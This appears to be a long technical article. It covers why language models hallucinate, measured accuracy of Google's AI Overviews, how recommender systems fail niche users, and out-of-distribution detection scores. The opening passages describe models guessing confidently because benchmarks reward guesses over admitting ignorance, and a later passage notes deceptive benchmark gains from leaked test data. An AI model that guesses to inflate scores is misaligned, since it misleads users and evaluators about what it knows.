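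Later training could teach a model to reply "I don't know", and to some extent it does. The second half of the argument is that testing limits this, because most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it always guesses, it will get about 64 right and 36 wrong, and it will rank above an identical model that admits ignorance and gets 60 right and none wrong. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as either right or wrong. The tenth gave partial credit for admitting ignorance, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a falsehood.

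On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that o4-mini still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. They propose that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. Adding search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still earns more points than declining whenever the search finds nothing useful.

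*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that grading rewards guesses, but argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, which grading only amplifies. Kalai's group disputes the general idea that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a simple program that never hallucinates because it looks up answers in a fixed database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says hallucination is not inevitable, while accepting that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

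The counterexample is correct, but it leaves out the difficult part. Unlike a database, which can check whether it contains an entry, a language model has no list of what it learned. It must estimate whether it knows the answer, and that estimate can be wrong. The practical disagreement is about how good the estimate could become if developers rewarded models for estimating well.

Some evidence suggests that training could make models better at admitting when they don't know an answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that gives models some reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models. But the main results come from mathematics problems. Failing to solve a problem is different from never having come across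 a name, so the results may not carry over.

The results for invented concepts also fit the incentive argument fairly well. When asked whether invented terms existed, Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to recognise 6.3% of them as invented, but it supplied meanings for 41.6%, so it often had information that should have stopped it from defining them. Answering "no" can earn a point on a yes-or-no question, but a test that asks for definitions will usually contain only real terms, so denying that a term exists would never earn one. However, imitating ordinary text would produce a similar gap, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

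### How accurate AI Overviews are

Three groups measured AI Overviews on a large scale in 2026, but they checked different things. An answer is correct if it agrees with the known facts, and a claim is supported if the cited pages back it up.

| Study | Searches | Claims that cited pages support | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | 4,326 short factual questions | 67% | About 91% of answers |
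| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending searches | 89.0% | Not measured |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 health questions | 56.7% | 54.2% of the points for accuracy |

The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews with SimpleQA at the request of the New York Times. About 91% of the Overviews it could assess in early 2026 contained the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by their links. Accuracy had risen since late 2025, when Google was using an older Gemini model, but The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers without full support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

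Google said the study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder. A spokesperson objected that SimpleQA doesn't resemble what people search for and that some of its official answers are wrong. Google prefers a fact-checked version with about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other. That answers the objection about wrong answers reasonably well, but it doesn't address whether the questions are typical. Oumi's figures for support have another weakness, because it compared each AI Overview only with the passages that Google's links pointed to. A claim supported further down the same page would count as unsupported.

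Xu and colleagues avoided this by using the full text of the cited pages. They split 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that 11.0% lacked consistent support. The pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checker on 98 of 100 sampled claims. Half of the searches were about sport, which usually gets plenty of recent coverage, and this probably helps explain why the result is so much better than the others.

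The health questions gave the worst results. In September 2026 Agnoli and colleagues submitted questions from HealthBench, for which doctors had listed what a good answer should and shouldn't contain. An AI Overview appeared for 96.4% of them. After correcting for their checking program's errors, the researchers estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual but had no citation. A language model graded the answers against the doctors' lists, and they earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy. An answer can lose points for leaving out a caveat, so the lost points don't all reflect false statements. Where the doctors had anticipated a particular false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the AI Overviews made it.

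An answer's accuracy, judged by the doctors' criteria, was unrelated to how well its statements matched their sources. Xu and colleagues similarly found that claims were not much more faithful to their sources when those sources were more credible. A company could therefore choose better pages and still have to deal with invented statements, or reduce invention and still choose poor pages.

None of the three studies gives an error rate for unusual queries, because none sampled data voids or questions about things that don't exist. Trending searches are popular by definition. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, but its makers chose questions with one known answer, which excludes topics nobody has written about. The health questions are long and varied, but most are about problems that medical websites cover thoroughly.

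Of the 3,481 AI Overviews in the health study, 327 cited no source. The questions that produced those 327 averaged 73.5 words, compared with 40.5 for the rest. Length is only a rough sign that a question is unusual, but Google still showed a written answer in these cases, without a link the reader could use to check it.

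## How recommenders fail unusual users and items

Recommenders mostly work from users' histories instead of queries. They tend to go wrong when a user or an item has a short or unusual record. The arithmetic of *matrix factorisation*, a method that became popular during a prediction contest Netflix opened in 2006, helps explain why.

### Predicting a rating from two vectors

For the contest, Netflix released more than 100 million film ratings from over 480,000 customers. Even so, Koren and Bell, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, note that about 99% of the possible pairs of customer and film had no rating. Matrix factorisation predicts the missing ratings with the formula

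$$\hat r_{ui} = \mu + b_i + b_u + q_i \cdot p_u$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $b_i$ is how far the film's ratings tend to lie above or below that average, and $b_u$ is the same for the user's ratings. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) give the example of predicting how Joe, a strict rater, will rate *Titanic*. If the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 stars more than average and Joe tends to give 0.3 stars less, the first three terms predict 3.9 stars.

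The last term measures the match between the film's embedding $q_i$ and the user's embedding $p_u$ by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. Training sets these numbers, which may correspond to something recognisable, such as comedy versus drama, or have no meaning that people can identify. Joe's strictness lowers all his predicted ratings equally, so a film's rank in his recommendations depends only on its appeal and its match with Joe.

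Training minimises the squared error on the known ratings plus a penalty, which is a constant $\lambda$ times the squares of the fitted numbers. Without the penalty, the model would fit every quirk of a user's few ratings. Suppose embeddings have just one number, fixed at 1 for silent films and 0 for all others, and a user has rated $n$ silent films. Let $e$ be the amount by which each rating exceeds what the averages predict. If the penalty counts once per user, the best value for the user is

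$$p_u = \frac{\sum e}{n + \lambda}$$

With a penalty of 4, one rating 2 points above expectation gives the user a value of 2/5 = 0.4. A silent film of average appeal then gets 0.4 points from the match, so it ranks below a popular comedy with an appeal of 1.0. Ten such ratings raise the user's value to 20/14 = 1.43, and the silent film ranks above the comedy. The two films tie after four such ratings.

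This caution is reasonable, because one high rating may only mean that the user was in a good mood. But it means the silent film fan has to rate several films before getting good suggestions, while people who like popular films can get them from the start.

### New users and new films

A user with no ratings has a value of zero, so every new user gets the same list, ordered by average appeal. New films have a similar problem. Koren and Bell describe a simple method that estimates a film's appeal by adding up its ratings' deviations from the average and dividing by the number of ratings plus a constant, typically 25 on the Netflix data. One rating 2 stars above average gives a new film an appeal of only 0.08 stars, whereas a hundred such ratings give it 1.6.

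Researchers call this the *cold start* problem. Koren and colleagues point out that a system that matches users with descriptions of items, such as a film's genre and actors, works better for new items but is generally less accurate. Another remedy is to use behaviour besides ratings. Even a person's choice of which films to rate reveals something about their taste, and using it made predictions on the Netflix data more accurate.

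The contest's test set had a larger share of ratings from people who rate few items than the training data did, and Koren and Bell describe these people as harder to predict. Some later tests leave them out. *Can Matrix Factorization Improve the Accuracy of Recommendations Provided to Grey Sheep Users?* (Gras, Brun and Boyer, 2017) excludes everyone with fewer than 20 ratings from a large film dataset to study unusual taste separately from cold start. This removed 11% of the users but only 2% of the ratings. A company that averages its error over ratings could therefore overlook poor recommendations for 11% of its users.

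### Popular items and niche tastes

*Popularity bias* is a recommender's tendency to suggest popular items more often than users' own histories would justify. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues, 2019) found that every algorithm tested suggested films much more popular than the ones its users had rated. The mismatch was worst for people with niche tastes. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) reports that these users kept getting popular films and none of the less popular ones they were interested in.

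In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation* (2019), Kowald, Schedl and Lex measured how much accuracy falls. They divided 3,000 users of the music site Last.fm into three equal groups by how closely their listening resembled everyone else's. The algorithms predicted how much each person listened to an artist on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The table gives the average error for one algorithm that relies on similar users and for a form of matrix factorisation.

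| Listeners | Artists per user | Error, similar users | Error, matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least mainstream | About 500 | 49.8 | 38.5 |
| Middle | 715 | 42.5 | 30.6 |
| Most mainstream | About 500 | 46.0 | 37.3 |

The least mainstream listeners got the worst predictions from all four personalised algorithms in the study, but with matrix factorisation their error was only 3% higher than the most mainstream listeners' error. The middle group got much better predictions than either, and the researchers think this is probably because its members had longer listening histories. If so, the length of a listener's history affected accuracy more here than how unusual their taste was.

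Niche users also differ widely from one another. Kowald's *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that among non-mainstream listeners, fans of ambient music got slightly more accurate recommendations than mainstream users, while fans of hard music got the least accurate. *Support the Underground* (2021) found that accuracy was higher for niche groups that also listened to other groups' music. Four groups are weak evidence for this pattern, but it makes sense because a recommender can learn about an ambient fan from many people who aren't ambient fans.

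### Users who match no group

Some people, whom researchers call *grey sheep*, have rated plenty of films and still get poor suggestions because they agree partly with several groups of users and closely with none. A likelier cause than shrinkage is that an embedding has few numbers, and training uses them for whatever reduces the total error most. Capturing a combination of tastes that only a few people share reduces it very little. Shrinkage can't be the main reason, because with a penalty of 4, someone with 103 ratings keeps 96% of their value.

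Gras and colleagues used the term "grey sheep" for the 6% of users whose ratings were least likely given how other people had rated the same films. These users had rated 103 films on average. The researchers predicted ratings using matrix factorisation with 20 numbers per embedding, then measured each user's typical error in stars, giving large errors extra weight. The median error was 1.18 for grey sheep and 0.78 for the other users. The median for all users was 0.80, which barely reflects the grey sheep's errors.

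Some of that gap may be unavoidable. A person who rates films erratically will also have unlikely ratings, and no model can predict them well. To find out how much a better model could do, the researchers tried three repairs:

- Training a model on grey sheep alone raised their median error to 1.27. Grey sheep differ from one another as well as from everybody else, so they have little to teach a model about each other.
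- Giving their ratings extra weight in a shared model didn't help.
- Training a separate model for each of 300 grey sheep, using that person's ratings and those of the 1,500 most similar ordinary users, lowered the median from 1.17 to 1.06.

The individual models removed more than a quarter of the gap, but a company with millions of users could hardly train one for each grey sheep. When these models didn't help a user much, the researchers tried up to 500 random sets of ordinary users until one reduced the error by at least 10%. This worked for 62% of these users, though some of the successes may be luck given so many attempts.

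### Gifts and shared accounts

A user's record may also be long and ordinary but reflect someone else's tastes. Suppose someone who dislikes silent films has rated two of them 2 points below expectation, which gives a value of −4/6 = −0.67. They then buy one as a gift, and the system counts the purchase as a rating 2 points above expectation. The value moves to −2/7 = −0.29, so one gift removes more than half of the recorded dislike. For someone with ten such low ratings, the same gift moves the value only from −1.43 to −1.2.

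Koren and colleagues suggest giving less weight to one-time events, which are less likely than recurring ones to reflect a person's opinion. If the gift counts a tenth as much as a rating, the first user's value becomes −0.62, close to where it started. But a new interest also begins with a single purchase, and a system that discounts one-time events will be slower to detect it.

Shared accounts are harder to fix this way, because both people's behaviour recurs. If one person rates ten silent films 2 points above expectation and another rates ten of them 2 points below, the account's value for silent films is zero, and the system treats the account as if its user had no preference about them. Koren and colleagues let a user's average rating change over time, partly because different members of a household may rate at different times. That helps if people take turns for months at a time, but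 not if they alternate every evening.

### How suggestions narrow the data

The silent film fan needs five ratings before a silent film outranks the comedy. But if the system shows only the top of its list, the fan keeps seeing comedies and may never get to rate a second silent film. The value then stays at 0.4, and judging by the log, this user seems to watch comedies. People who searched for "hotels in georgia" and wanted the country had the same problem, because they had no relevant results to click.

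*The Impact of Popularity Bias on Fairness and Calibration in Recommendation* (2019) describes a cycle in which each round of suggestions makes popular items more popular at the expense of the rest, though some algorithms amplify the bias more than others. *Leave No User Behind* (2021) notes that earlier suggestions can also influence how users rate things later. A recommender's log therefore partly reflects its own past choices, and retraining on more of it won't necessarily correct them. The system can collect better data by sometimes showing items it has little data on, but some of those suggestions will be bad.

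### Shopping in early 2020

Tastes usually drift slowly, and Koren and colleagues account for this by letting their model's fitted numbers change over time. In early 2020, the coronavirus pandemic changed buying habits within days. At the end of February, terms for COVID-19 products took less than a week to fill Amazon's top ten searches in several countries, according to the Benton Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*.

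The grocery delivery company Instacart had a model that predicted whether a store would have a given product. When the model predicted that a product was unlikely to be in stock, the app suggested that the customer choose a replacement, though the model itself wasn't a recommender. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reports that the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% starting in mid-March, as customers emptied shelves of toilet paper, eggs and hand sanitiser.

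Instacart's engineers cut the training data from several weeks to at most ten days, updated the predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and retuned the model's settings. By June the model's accuracy was back to about 85%. The drawback of using only recent data is that ten days contain few observations of a product that sells once a week.

The products and stores were familiar, but the correct prediction for each had changed, so a detector for unfamiliar inputs would probably not have flagged toilet paper. Instacart could see the problem because its shoppers marked every item as found or not found. A film recommender rarely gets such clear feedback, since someone who ignores a suggestion may dislike it or just be busy.

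### Recommending combinations nobody has bought

Researchers often test recommenders for distribution shift by splitting existing data in new ways. *Large Language Model Enhanced Graph Invariant Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2025), for example, tests on data in which popular and obscure items appear about equally often. In *How Well Does Generative Recommendation Generalize?* (2026), Ding, Guo and colleagues kept the usual test of predicting the last item in each user's history, but sorted the cases by how much the training data could help.

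In the easiest cases, some user in the training data had chosen the correct item immediately after the same previous item. In most other cases, a model could infer this step by combining steps it had seen. For example, if some people bought a racket and then balls, and others bought balls and then a bag, the model might suggest the bag to someone who has just bought a racket. The remaining cases had no such connection, sometimes because the item was new. The table shows nDCG@10 on Amazon sports goods for two models. SASRec treats each item as a separate unit, while TIGER describes items with codes that similar items partly share.

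| Step from the last item to the right one | Share of cases | SASRec | TIGER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 5.1% | 28.2 | 16.6 |
| Could be inferred | 84.7% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Neither | 10.2% | 0.04 | 0.03 |

On all seven datasets, both models scored at least six times higher on steps they had seen than on steps they had to infer, and close to zero on the rest. The test counts only the item the user chose next as correct, so many suggestions that scored nothing may still have suited the user. The drop from one row to the next is therefore more informative than the low scores.

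A language model can improve recommendations most for users who were already easier to serve, even though its training text covers rackets and bags whether or not any customer bought them together. In *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation*, Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen with 4 billion parameters to predict the next item on three Amazon datasets. It relied more than TIGER did on pairs of consecutive purchases from the training data. In five of six settings, its advantage over TIGER was larger for users whose next item such pairs could predict.

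Kim and colleagues then trained the model to list related items as well, including ones with similar descriptions. On sports goods, the model then ranked the right item in its top five 50% more often for users whom the pairs didn't cover, and 17% more often for the others. The model could apparently learn useful connections beyond the pairs, but training it only to predict the next purchase hadn't taught it to use them.

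Tests of language models can also mislead because the models may have been trained on the public datasets used to test them. *Benchmark Leakage Trap* (2026) found that exposure to data from the same domain as the test produced deceptive gains, while exposure to data from other domains usually made recommendations worse. A good score on old film ratings is therefore weak evidence that a language model can handle films released next month.

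### Do offline tests predict what users experience?

The tests above are *offline*, meaning that researchers hide part of a log and check whether a model can predict it. The hidden part has the same gaps as the rest. If the old system never showed a film to a user, researchers can't tell from the log whether that user would have liked it.

Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, checked ordinary offline tests against more complete feedback. On the MovieLens film dataset, they ranked 97 model configurations with ordinary tests, then ranked them again using the judgments of 51 users who had said how much they wanted to see a broad selection of films. They compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. When models were scored on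 how well their first ten suggestions matched films that users were very interested in, the highest correlation for any ordinary test was only 0.29. The model that did best by the users' judgments, a form of matrix factorisation, ranked 40th in that test.

The second dataset, KuaiRec, came from a short-video app and included 1,411 people who had been shown almost all of 3,327 videos. Here the correlation was negative for every test design, from −0.17 to −0.59, so the winner of an ordinary test would often have been a worse model. The reversal may be partly peculiar to this dataset, because the ordinary tests hid random views instead of the latest ones and some models had to treat the share of a video watched as a rating.

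A live experiment gave offline tests more support. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, divided customers of the German online shop OTTO into five groups and showed them 26.5 million suggestions over two weeks. Each group got the same model with a different balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. A 1% higher offline score for predicting clicks was associated with a 0.9% higher click rate but 0.2% fewer purchases per click, though total sales still rose. Offline tests can evidently predict behaviour close to what they measure, at least for versions of a single model.

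None of these comparisons shows whether offline tests pick the best model for unusual users, yet companies use offline tests to discard most candidates before any customer sees them. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) explains that live experiments need millions of users to detect small effects, so only a few candidates get one. If a new model lowered every grey sheep's error by 0.11 stars, as the individual models did at the median, the average error over all users would fall by less than 0.01 stars. A company would probably miss that improvement unless it measured the error for grey sheep separately.

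## Scores that flag out-of-distribution inputs

A company that wants to avoid errors on unusual inputs, or count them separately, first has to find those inputs. It usually does this by adding a detector to a model it has already trained. The detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input $x$. Papers differ on the direction of the score, but here a higher score means a more familiar input.

1. The builder computes the score for a set of normal inputs that the model didn't train on.
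2. The builder picks a threshold $t$ that 95% of those scores exceed.
3. In use, the detector flags any input with $S(x) < t$.

This procedure needs no examples of strange inputs, and it is known in advance that the detector will flag about 5% of normal inputs. How many strange inputs it catches depends on the score. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as a statistical test of the hypothesis that an input comes from the training distribution.

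### Scores from the logits

The oldest of these scores for neural networks is the classifier's own confidence, the *maximum softmax probability*:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that a classifier's confidence can help flag out-of-distribution inputs even when that confidence is high. A network for handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. Its confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because it was usually even more confident about digits and detection requires only that the two groups rank in the right order.

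Results on text varied. A classifier of film reviews separated them from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. The AUROC was 0.75 for a classifier that learned 15 newsgroup topics and received posts on five others. It was only 0.61 for a program that labels parts of speech in newspaper articles and received blog posts, which have a fairly similar style.

Low confidence can also mean that several labels are plausible. A classifier with a thousand classes may recognise a dog easily but split the probability among four similar breeds, so that a familiar photograph gets a low score. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the *maximum logit* instead:

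$$S_{\text{logit}}(x) = \max_k z_k$$

When four classes have similarly high logits, the classifier's confidence is low, but the largest logit is still high. Scoring inputs by the largest logit instead of by confidence made almost no difference with ten classes, but with 365 kinds of scene it raised the average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86. Most of that gain came from noise, artificial blobs and textures. On photographs of 69 other kinds of scene, AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64.

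The *energy score* uses all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, borrowed the formula for energy from physics, where lower energy means a more probable state. The score is therefore the negative energy:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x) = T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Softmax divides by this sum and so discards the overall level of the logits, which energy keeps. With $T = 1$, the score equals the maximum logit minus the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability. It exceeds the maximum logit by at most $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, which explains why energy and the maximum logit often perform alike as scores.

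Liu and colleagues tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of images of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its confidence was 1.0 for a normal photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but the energy scores were further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11. Across six sets of out-of-distribution images, using energy instead of confidence cut the share that the detector accepted as normal (FPR@95) from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on images of textures.

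Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of familiar inputs. Training tends to do this but doesn't guarantee it, because adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but not the training loss.

### Three queries by hand

Suppose the travel site's classifier produces the following logits for three queries. The first query is familiar but fits two departments, and the second is the visa question. The third is a complaint that mentions all three departments, though none of them can help.

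| Query | Logits for flights, hotels, car hire | Softmax probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "flight and hotel deals in Osaka" | 9, 8, 1 | 0.73 | 9.31 |
| "can I appeal a refused visa" | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 4.07 |
| "visa refused, lost my flight, hotel and car" | 7, 6, 6 | 0.58 | 7.55 |

For the first query, the exponentials of the logits are about 8,103, 2,981 and 3, and their sum is 11,087. The softmax probability is 8,103/11,087 = 0.73, and the energy score is the natural logarithm of 11,087, or 9.31. For the visa question, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and their sum is 58.3. The softmax probability is 54.6/58.3 = 0.94, and the energy score is 4.07.

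Suppose that 95% of ordinary queries have a softmax probability above 0.80 and an energy score above 6. The softmax detector wrongly flags the request for deals and wrongly accepts the visa question. The energy detector gets both right. The softmax detector correctly flags the complaint, but the energy detector accepts it because words such as "flight" and "hotel" have raised every logit.

### Distance from the training examples

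Logits summarise the input in terms of the known classes. A detector can instead take the embedding from the layer just before the logits and measure its distance from the embeddings of the training examples.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat each class as a cloud of points around an average. Let $h(x)$ be the embedding of an input and $\mu_c$ the average embedding of class $c$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how widely the embeddings spread around their class averages in each direction, pooled over all classes:

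$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} (h(x_i) - \mu_c)(h(x_i) - \mu_c)^\top$$

The score is the negative squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest class:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -(h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to distance in directions where normal embeddings vary little. If the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, an embedding two units from the average has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1 in the first direction and 4/0.25 = 16 in the second. The builder needs labelled training examples to compute the averages, but doesn't have to retrain the network.

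With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and images of house numbers as the unusual inputs, this score reached an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for softmax probability. Adding a small adjustment to each input and combining the distances from several layers raised it to 0.991. However, the builder has to choose how to weight the layers, which Lee and colleagues did using a separate set of validation examples.

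The method assumes that each class forms a cloud with a bell-curve shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption on real embeddings and rejected it. Their method, usually called KNN, makes no assumption about shape. It scales every embedding to length one, giving $\hat h(x)$, and finds the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example:

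$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\,\lVert \hat h(x) - \hat h(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

Here $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest training example. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10, so a single odd training example nearby can't make a strange input look normal. The calculation is the same as in dense retrieval, with the training set as the document collection. Fast indexes make it practical for large collections, but the system has to store an embedding for every training example.

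On CIFAR-10, KNN accepted 29% of strange images, compared with 38% for both energy and Mahalanobis distance and 58% for softmax probability. The network's training method mattered even more. After contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of same-class images together, KNN accepted only 11% of strange images, though it still accepted 39% of those from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes.

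### Disagreement within an ensemble

Another approach is to train several networks and compare their outputs. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five by default. Each network trains on all the data but starts from different random weights and receives the examples in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the average:

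$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}$$

Training pushes all $M$ networks towards the same outputs on the training examples but doesn't require them to agree elsewhere. A common measure of disagreement uses *entropy*, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest for an even split:

$$D(x) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p^{(m)})$$

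High disagreement means an unfamiliar input, so the detector's score is $-D(x)$. For example, if two networks each give two classes 50%, the average prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and so does each network's prediction, so the disagreement is zero. If one network gives 95% to the first class and the other gives 95% to the second, the average is still 50–50, but each network's entropy is 0.20, so the disagreement is 0.49. The average alone can't distinguish a query that fits two departments from one on which the networks disagree.

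Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that their ensembles gave more uncertain predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and did at least as well as a popular, less compute-intensive method that randomly switches off parts of one network. But five networks take five times as much compute to train and run as one, and they can all be wrong in the same way if they rely on the same features.

### Training on sample outliers

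The scores so far need no strange examples. *Outlier exposure* uses some during training. Hein and colleagues had trained a digit classifier to be unsure about noise, but it remained confident about letters. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, instead used large, varied collections of real images and text. For a classifier with $K$ classes, the method minimises

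$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_{in}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D_{out}}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')\Bigr]$$

The first term is the usual penalty on normal examples from $D_{in}$. The second applies to outliers from $D_{out}$ and is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. If the travel site used the visa question as an outlier, the classifier's current output would give a penalty of 2.40, and equal probabilities for the three classes would lower it to $\log 3$, or 1.10. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text. At test time, the detector still uses the softmax probability as its score.

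For text classifiers, the outliers were sentences from Wikipedia. For a classifier that sorts questions into 50 types, the AUROC rose from 0.821 to 0.993 on several kinds of text it had never trained on. At a threshold that caught 90% of these texts, false alarms fell from 43.5% of normal questions to 0.8%. Distorting normal images to make outliers didn't work, because the network memorised the pattern of the distortion.

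Liu and colleagues adapted outlier exposure to energy scores, penalising normal examples with too much energy and outliers with too little. On CIFAR-10, their version accepted 3.3% of out-of-distribution images, compared with 8.5% for ordinary outlier exposure. In these tests, both versions drew their outliers from an unusually suitable source, the collection of 80 million small photographs from which CIFAR-10 was taken. A company with a private query log would have to find outliers equally close to its own traffic.

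### How benchmarks choose strange inputs

Early papers often chose their own test images, and some tuned their detectors on the same kind of unusual input they later used for testing. *OpenOOD* (2022) introduced a shared benchmark of 35 methods to make results comparable. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to about 40 methods and larger image collections.

The benchmark treats one image collection as normal and takes strange images from collections whose classes don't overlap with it. For CIFAR-10, the *near-OOD* images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show single objects. For example, a classifier with a "truck" class must flag a pickup truck because pickup trucks are a separate class in CIFAR-100. The *far-OOD* images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Zhang and colleagues removed more than a thousand images from each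 of two collections because they overlapped with the normal classes. They also kept the strange images used for tuning and outlier exposure separate from the test categories.

ImageNet's thousand normal classes made it hard to divide out-of-distribution (OOD) images into near and far by meaning. Image collections were instead labeled near-OOD or far-OOD by how hard they were to detect. Near-OOD scores on ImageNet are therefore lower partly because of how the collections were labeled.

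The table gives AUROC for the scores above and for ASH, which removes and rescales some of the network's internal values before computing the logits.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Maximum logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
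| KNN | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | Not tested | Not tested |

A researcher could make almost any of these methods look good by choosing the right test. ASH was the worst method here on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. KNN beat softmax probability on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 but lost to it on ImageNet. The large advantage over softmax that Energy showed in its original paper disappears on near-OOD images.

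Outlier exposure did well on CIFAR-10, where its training outliers came from the same larger collection as some of the near-OOD test images, though from different classes. On the far-OOD images for a 200-class version of ImageNet, it scored 0.890, slightly below the 0.901 of ordinary softmax probability. Outlier exposure probably helps most when the training outliers resemble the unusual inputs the system later receives.

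Zhang and colleagues also ran a *full-spectrum* test, which counts blurred, restyled and newly collected photographs of known classes as normal. A blurry photograph of a dog still belongs to the dog class, just as the rambling request for a flight to Osaka still belongs to the flights department. Every current approach did significantly worse on this test. Jaziri and colleagues prove that, for any single score, different distributions of inputs can produce exactly the same distribution of scores, which explains part of the difficulty. In their tests, distorted images of known classes and images of new classes often got overlapping scores. Their alternative takes several measurements while an image generator removes noise from the input, and uses them to detect a shift and identify its kind.

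### Matching the score to the network

The best score also depends on the network. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (November 2025), Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on four image collections. They trained a convolutional network, an older design that analyzes an image starting from small patches, from scratch in three ways. They also adapted a vision transformer, a newer design, that had already been trained on other images. They used embeddings from another model, CLIP, to sort the out-of-distribution collections into near, middle and far, rather than sorting them by hand. For each setting, they identified which scores were statistically tied for first place.

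| Task | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors on normal images | Softmax-based scores | Softmax-based scores |
| Near-OOD | Energy, maximum logit | No single family |
| Middle and far OOD | Scores based on the geometry of embeddings | Mostly scores based on reconstruction |

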